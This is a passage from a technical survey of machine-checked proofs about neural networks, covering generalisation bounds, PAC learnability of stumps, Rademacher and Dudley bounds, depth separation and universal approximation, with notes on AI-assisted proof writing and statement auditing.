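None of these theorems shows that training a deep network makes it robust. The gradient theorems guarantee the direction of a step and would still hold if training diverged. The convergence theorems rely on separable data, a shrinking error or a falling energy, and nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds when training the image classifiers discussed earlier.

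Developers can prove a network robust without proving that its training converges. They can train with a loss that includes a lower bound, computed by interval propagation, on how far the correct class's score exceeds the others, then run interval propagation on the finished network. The soundness theorem for interval propagation holds for whatever weights training produces.

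## What is proved about generalisation and expressive power

A network can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far performance on new data can differ from performance on the training data. It treats the data as random, so its proof needs probability theory, which the robustness proofs above did not. Other theorems concern expressive power, meaning which functions a network of a given size and shape can compute.

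### Counting the possible networks

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, used Coq to prove generalisation bounds for networks trained in TensorFlow. Their system, MLCert, represents a learner as two functions:

```
Record Learner (X Y Hypers Params : Type) := {
  predict : Hypers -> Params -> X -> Y;
  update  : Hypers -> X * Y -> Params -> Params
}.
```

`X` is the type of examples, `Y` the type of labels and `Params` the type of weights. `Hypers` holds settings such as the learning rate. Training goes through the data a fixed number of times and calls `update` on each example.

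The accuracy of parameters p on one labelled example is 1 if `predict` returns the label and 0 otherwise. The empirical accuracy of p is its average accuracy on the m training examples, and the expected accuracy is its average over the distribution D from which the examples come. D is unknown, so the expected accuracy cannot be computed, but a theorem can bound how far it falls below the empirical accuracy.

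Suppose first that someone fixes p before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(empirical accuracy > expected accuracy + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²m).

Training chooses p after seeing the data, so this inequality doesn't apply directly. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, although any particular person almost certainly won't. Similarly, if we choose the network that does best on the training data from among many, it may have done well there by chance.

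The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let H be the set of all possible parameter settings, and assume it is finite. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over H gives

P(some p in H has empirical accuracy > expected accuracy + ε) ≤ |H| e^(−2ε²m).

The trained network is one of the members of H, so the bound covers it however the training works. In the Coq theorem, an arbitrary function called `oracle`, from training sets to parameters, stands for TensorFlow. If the right side is to equal a small failure probability δ, then

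ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

#### The bound in numbers

Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks on images of handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection. Each has 784 inputs, ten hidden ReLUs and ten outputs, which makes 7,940 weights. One network stores each weight in 2 bits. With four 16-bit numbers for shifting and scaling the weights, its parameters take up 15,944 bits, so |H| is 2^15,944 and ln|H| is about 11,052. For m = 240,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹,

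ε = √((11,052 + 20.7) / 480,000) ≈ 0.152.

The other network has 16-bit weights and 127,104 bits in total. The same formula gives 0.428, which the article reports as 0.429. A separate test set needs no union bound, because training fixed the network before anyone looked at the test images. With 40,000 test images, ε is √(20.7/80,000), or about 0.016.

Subtracting ε from the measured accuracy gives the guaranteed accuracy:

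| Weights | Training accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its guarantee from training data is weaker because there are many more possible networks of its kind. The formula gives an ε below 1 only if the parameters total fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. The CIFAR-10 network from the section on bounds has 1.82 million weights. With 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images, ε would be about 20, so the formula would give no guarantee.

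The test-set bound doesn't depend on the network's size, so it is much more useful in practice, but it requires that nobody used the test set to choose the network. If a team tries 1,000 networks on the same test images and keeps the best, the union bound applies again with |H| = 1,000. This raises ε only from 0.0161 to 0.0186, provided the team decided on the 1,000 networks without looking at the test results.

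#### What MLCert assumes

Bagnall and Stewart list these axioms:

- Pinsker's inequality, which relates the relative entropy of two distributions to the distance between them;
- Gibbs' inequality, by which relative entropy is never negative;
- the types of vectors and floating-point numbers, and the operations on them;
- lemmas that count how many vectors and floating-point numbers there are.

The first axiom fits a standard proof of Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the expected accuracy, the probability of exceeding it by ε is at most e^(−mK), where K is the relative entropy between a coin with bias p + ε and one with bias p. Pinsker's inequality gives K ≥ 2ε². Both axioms are textbook theorems assumed for convenience, and the first axiom in its usual form implies the second.

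The counting lemmas matter more for the numerical guarantee, since they determine |H|. An axiom that gave a 2-bit number two possible values instead of four would halve ln|H| and make the guarantee look much stronger than it is. The axioms about floating-point operations carry less risk because the bound holds for any `predict` function, however the program rounds, as long as people measure the accuracy of the program they deploy.

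The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from D and that the expected accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1. Independence is essential, and Coq cannot check it. The accuracy condition is mathematically unnecessary, because a perfect classifier can't do better on the sample than in general, and one that is always wrong will be wrong on the sample too. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) adds that the theorem's proof covers only discrete distributions, which is no real restriction for digital images.

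Coq's kernel checked a bound on the probability that a training set gives a misleading estimate of accuracy. This bound depends on the number of parameter bits, not on the weights. The figures of 92.5% and 95.8% come from running extracted code with an unverified image loader and a Python script that averages the results, so the table's guarantees are not Coq theorems about those two networks.

#### Why the bound does not cover adversarial inputs

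Expected accuracy is an average over D, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs from D. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1,000 evenly spaced intervals, each 10⁻⁶ wide. It is right 99.9% of the time, yet every input lies within about 0.0005 of one it gets wrong. A generalisation bound limits the total size of the regions where the network is wrong, but not where they are. Bagnall and Stewart also exclude attackers who poison the training data or interfere with the sampling, and any change in D after deployment.

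The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any yes-or-no property of an example, including "the network is right here and a certificate proves it robust". For Murray's MNIST network, this property held, with rounding included, on 95.31% of 10,000 test images. For δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is 0.032, so it would hold for at least 92% of future digits. This assumes that the future digits come from the same distribution as the test images, and that nobody used those images to choose the network.

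### Learning from an infinite class

The union bound is useless if H is infinite, as it is when weights are real numbers. Decision stumps, which label a number x as 1 if x ≤ t and as 0 otherwise, are a simple infinite class. Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that stumps are PAC learnable. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that for any ε and δ, enough examples ensure that the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

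Their example is a blood test. Patients have a disease if their protein level is at most some unknown t. From data on n patients, the learner estimates t as the highest level among those with the disease, or 0 if nobody has it. This estimate never exceeds t, so the learner can only misclassify patients whose level is between the estimate and t.

The textbook argument picks a point θ such that the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. If any training example falls in that interval, the estimate is at least θ and the error is at most ε. All n examples miss the interval with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so n is large enough when (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 examples suffice.

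Tassarotti and colleagues found that two textbooks present this argument although θ may not exist. If x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and t = 0.5, the interval from θ to t has probability 0.5 when θ ≤ 0 and probability 0 otherwise. No θ gives 0.25. The repair is to take

θ = sup {d : P(d ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε}.

The interval then has probability at least ε when it includes θ and at most ε when it excludes θ. The first inequality ensures that some example probably lands in the interval, and the second limits the error. A third textbook defines θ correctly. It calls θ's properties "not hard to see", but proving them was the hardest part of the formalisation. All three books prove the theorem again later by other means, so it was never in doubt. An erratum had already pointed out the mistake.

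The textbooks also omit the proofs of measurability. Probability theory on the real line assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets, so a rigorous proof has to show that every event it uses is one of them. These steps take up about a quarter of the Lean proof. Function types have no standard choice of measurable sets, so the formal learner returns the threshold t instead of a classifier.

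The article's prose contains a small error that the Lean version avoids. The prose theorem requires n to be at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1, and the Lean theorem requires n to exceed that number. The Lean condition is sufficient because a vector of type `vec A n` has n + 1 entries. The prose theorem draws only n examples, which is one too few. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, it allows a single example, but with uniform data and t = 1, one example achieves the required error only half the time.

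The theorem assumes that some stump labels every patient correctly. Real medical data contain noise, and the article leaves that more general case to future work.

### Measuring a class by its fit to random signs

Larger infinite classes need a substitute for ln|H|. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, use a measure of how well a class can fit noise. Attach a random sign σₖ = ±1 to each of n examples and find the function f in the class whose values match the signs best. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average, over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, of

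sup over f of |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n|.

A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every pattern has complexity 1. A single function has complexity close to 0 when n is large.

Let U be the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between a function's average on the sample and its true average. If R is the expected Rademacher complexity and no function exceeds b in absolute value, the Lean theorem gives

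P(U ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ e^(−ε²n / 2b²).

The first step of the proof shows that the expected value of U is at most 2R. It replaces the unknown true average with the average on a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example with its counterpart in that sample reverses the sign of one term but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so random signs can be introduced. The second step uses McDiarmid's inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues also prove. Because changing one example moves U by at most 2b/n, the inequality limits how far U is likely to rise above its expected value.

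For linear functions w · x with ‖w‖ ≤ W and ‖x‖ ≤ X in Euclidean length, they prove that the complexity is at most XW/√n for n examples. The best w for a given sign pattern points in the direction of the signed sum of the examples, and the cross terms in that sum's squared length average to zero. With X = W = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, whereas MLCert's gets worse with each additional weight.

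Measurability is a problem here too, because U is a supremum over infinitely many functions, and if there are uncountably many, it need not be measurable even when each function is. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes. They then extend it to classes whose functions vary continuously with their parameters, where a countable dense set of parameters, such as the rational ones, gives the same supremum. The average over D must also vary continuously with the parameters, which requires the bound b and a condition on the topology of the parameters. They could not find these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

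They also prove a version of Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the complexity of a class by its covering numbers. N(u) is the number of balls of radius u needed to cover the class, with the distance between two functions measured on the sample. If every function has length at most c in that distance and 0 < ε < c/2, the complexity without the absolute value is at most

4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, integrated from ε to c/2.

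To use this for a deep network, someone would have to bound the network's covering numbers. The worked examples in the article are linear.

### Sharper bounds and a statement that is too weak

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised a more advanced theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. One main result concerns a function f with Lipschitz bound L, applied to a vector X of independent standard normal variables:

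P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−t² / 2L²).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. For L = 1, the function differs from its average by 3 or more with probability at most 2.2%, even if it depends on a million variables. Zhang and colleagues combine this bound with their own version of Dudley's theorem to bound the error of least-squares regression. They consider only functions close to the true one, which gives better rates than treating the whole class at once.

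Their theorems have hypotheses that textbooks usually omit, for example that certain suprema are bounded and have a finite average. The hypotheses are necessary because of Lean's conventions for undefined cases. In Lean, the integral of a function with no finite integral is 0, so without the hypothesis an "average" of 0 could mean that no average exists. Their own definition of entropy also returns 0 for a set that no finite number of balls can cover. Dudley's theorem would be false for such sets, so the formal version requires the set to be totally bounded.

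The theorem on linear regression, as printed, is much weaker than it looks. In words, it is:

for every sample size, model and least-squares estimator, there are C₁, C₂ > 0 such that the squared error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r).

Here σ is the noise level and r the rank of the data matrix. The constants come last, so they may depend on everything before them, including n. Any estimator then satisfies the conclusion, even one that ignores the data. The estimator's error is always finite, so a large enough C₁ makes the event at least 50% likely, and a small enough C₂ brings the required probability below 50%. To express the intended rate, the theorem would have to fix C₁ and C₂ before n and the model. The more general error bound behind it has explicit constants and doesn't have this problem, so the stronger statement can probably be proved.

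### Who wrote the proofs and who checked the statements

Sonoda and colleagues wrote most of their proofs by hand over more than two years. From mid-2025 they used AI for tedious steps, such as conversions between types of number, but found that it could not reliably produce whole proofs. For Zhang and colleagues' library, people planned the proofs and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, wrote them under about 500 hours of supervision. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the AI proved about 15% of the library's declarations alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a full proof in ordinary language, while the remaining 15% needed a person to step in. They describe the library as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of existing Lean code, including some from Sonoda and colleagues' project.

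Zhang and colleagues found three false statements that the AI had missed in several rounds of its own checks. One bounded an integral from above by a rectangle, which fails if the function isn't monotone. In each case the AI kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found a counterexample. The researchers call proving a wrongly formalised statement their most dangerous failure, and recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

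These three mistakes were safer because they made the statements false, and a sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak can still be proved, so the kernel does not reveal the mistake. The regression theorem, for example, has a complete proof and would pass any audit of its axioms.

FormalSLT, a Lean library by Robert Sneiderman, relies heavily on such audits. *From Agents to Axioms*, a 2026 workshop paper about the library, describes a process that treats every machine-written change as untrusted. A change enters the library only if Lean can build it, automated checks find no gaps such as `sorry`, and `#print axioms` lists nothing unexpected. In a run of just under 62 hours in May 2026, AI agents proposed 67 changes, and 60 entered the library. It then had 412 theorems and lemmas in 20,080 lines. The audit covered 107 selected results,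 and the accepted ones depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

FormalSLT has since grown to cover the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For stumps this is 1, because no stump labels the lower of two points 0 and the higher one 1. It also includes contraction, the step that carries a Rademacher bound from a predictor's outputs to its loss, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which Bagnall and Stewart had suggested using to tighten their results. PAC-Bayes bounds use the relative entropy between a distribution over networks chosen after training and one fixed beforehand, instead of counting networks.

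In one example from the library's documentation, two predictors forecast the same stream of data, and at each reporting time the user picks the one with the lower loss so far. A replay on 8,224 observations gives an upper bound of 0.073 on the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The theorem bounds the average risk over the steps already observed, not the risk after deployment. Another result holds for all sample sizes at once, but only for independent draws from one distribution. According to the documentation, it does not cover stopping whenever the results look good.

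Two other Lean projects overlap with this one. The Formal Learning Theory Kernel proves the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which in its usual form is that a hypothesis class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. People guided an AI-driven search for its proofs, and the work led to a correction of a measurability claim in a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth. StatsMLlib covers probability, statistics and learning theory in 90 modules, none of which uses `sorry`, added axioms or `native_decide`.

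### What deep networks can express

A class that can express more functions can also fit more noise, so its generalisation bounds tend to be looser. People accept looser bounds because some functions need a rich class, and a deep network can provide one with relatively few units. Alexander Bentkamp, Jasmin Blanchette and Dietrich Klakow proved a theorem about this advantage of depth in Isabelle/HOL, following an argument by Cohen and colleagues. According to Tassarotti and colleagues, they finished the formalisation only 14 months after the original article appeared.

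The theorem concerns convolutional arithmetic circuits, networks that alternate between weighted sums and products. Suppose the input consists of N vectors x₁, …, x_N, each with r entries. A deep circuit can compute

(x₁ · x₂)(x₃ · x₄) … (x_{N−1} · x_N)

by multiplying matching entries, adding them up and multiplying the results in pairs. A shallow circuit has only one layer of products, so it must write the function as a sum of terms, each a product of N factors with one factor for each input vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives r^(N/2) such terms. For r = 10 and N = 16 that is 100 million.

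The proof shows that no shallow circuit can compute this function with fewer terms, and that this deep circuit is typical. A function of this form corresponds to an N-dimensional tensor. Rearranging the tensor's entries into a matrix turns each term of a shallow circuit into a matrix of rank at most 1, so a shallow circuit with Z terms gives a matrix of rank at most Z. The function above gives the identity matrix of size r^(N/2), which has full rank. For deep circuits in general, the determinant of a submatrix of that size is a polynomial in the weights. The example shows that this polynomial is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of volume zero. For almost all weights of the deep circuit, a shallow circuit that computes the same function therefore needs at least r^(N/2) terms.

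Isabelle's types caused a problem, as they do for matrices. The standard definition of volume puts the number of dimensions into the type, but here the dimension is the number of weights, which has to be calculated within the proof. Bentkamp and colleagues defined a version that takes the dimension as an ordinary number. They also separated the algebra from the measure theory, which gave a stronger result than the original: the exceptional weights all lie in the zero set of one polynomial. About 5,000 of their 7,000 lines went into general libraries, and the proof uses only the standard axioms of higher-order logic.

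The formal theorem compares only the deepest circuit with the shallowest, while Cohen and colleagues also covered the depths in between. Few people use these circuits in practice. For convolutional networks with ReLU, the corresponding claim about almost all weights is false, because the weights for which a small shallow network can match the deep one have nonzero volume.

### Approximating any continuous function

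Universal approximation theorems state that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. In *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) proved such a theorem in Isabelle/HOL for functions of one variable. The activation σ can be any bounded function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞.

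The proof builds a staircase. It divides the interval from a to b into N equal steps with end points x₁ = a, …, x_{N+1} = b, and adds one point x₀ to the left of a. The network is

G(x) = f(a) σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ (f(x_k) − f(x_{k−1})) σ(w(x − x_k)), summed over k from 2 to N + 1.

When w is large, each σ is close to a switch that turns on at x_k and raises the output from f(x_{k−1}) to f(x_k). The error comes from the switches not being perfectly sharp, which a larger w reduces, and from f varying within each step, which a larger N reduces.

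The proof also gives a sufficient number of neurons. Let η be ε divided by sup|f| + 2 sup|σ| + 2, and choose δ so that f changes by less than η over any distance below δ. Any N greater than 3, 2(b − a)/δ and 1/η is enough. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the usual sigmoid and ε = 0.1, η is 0.02 and δ can be 0.01, so N = 201 is enough and the network has 202 neurons. The theorem states only that some N and w exist, so a user who needs the number has to extract it from the proof.

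ReLU is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ 1, so it can serve as σ, and a ReLU network with twice as many neurons achieves the same accuracy. For networks with several inputs, George and colleagues report a Lean proof for ReLU on bounded, closed regions, including boxes such as [−1, 1]^d.

Both theorems use real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Bryant and colleagues write that a network can "learn" f in this way, but their construction uses the values of f at every grid point and involves no training.
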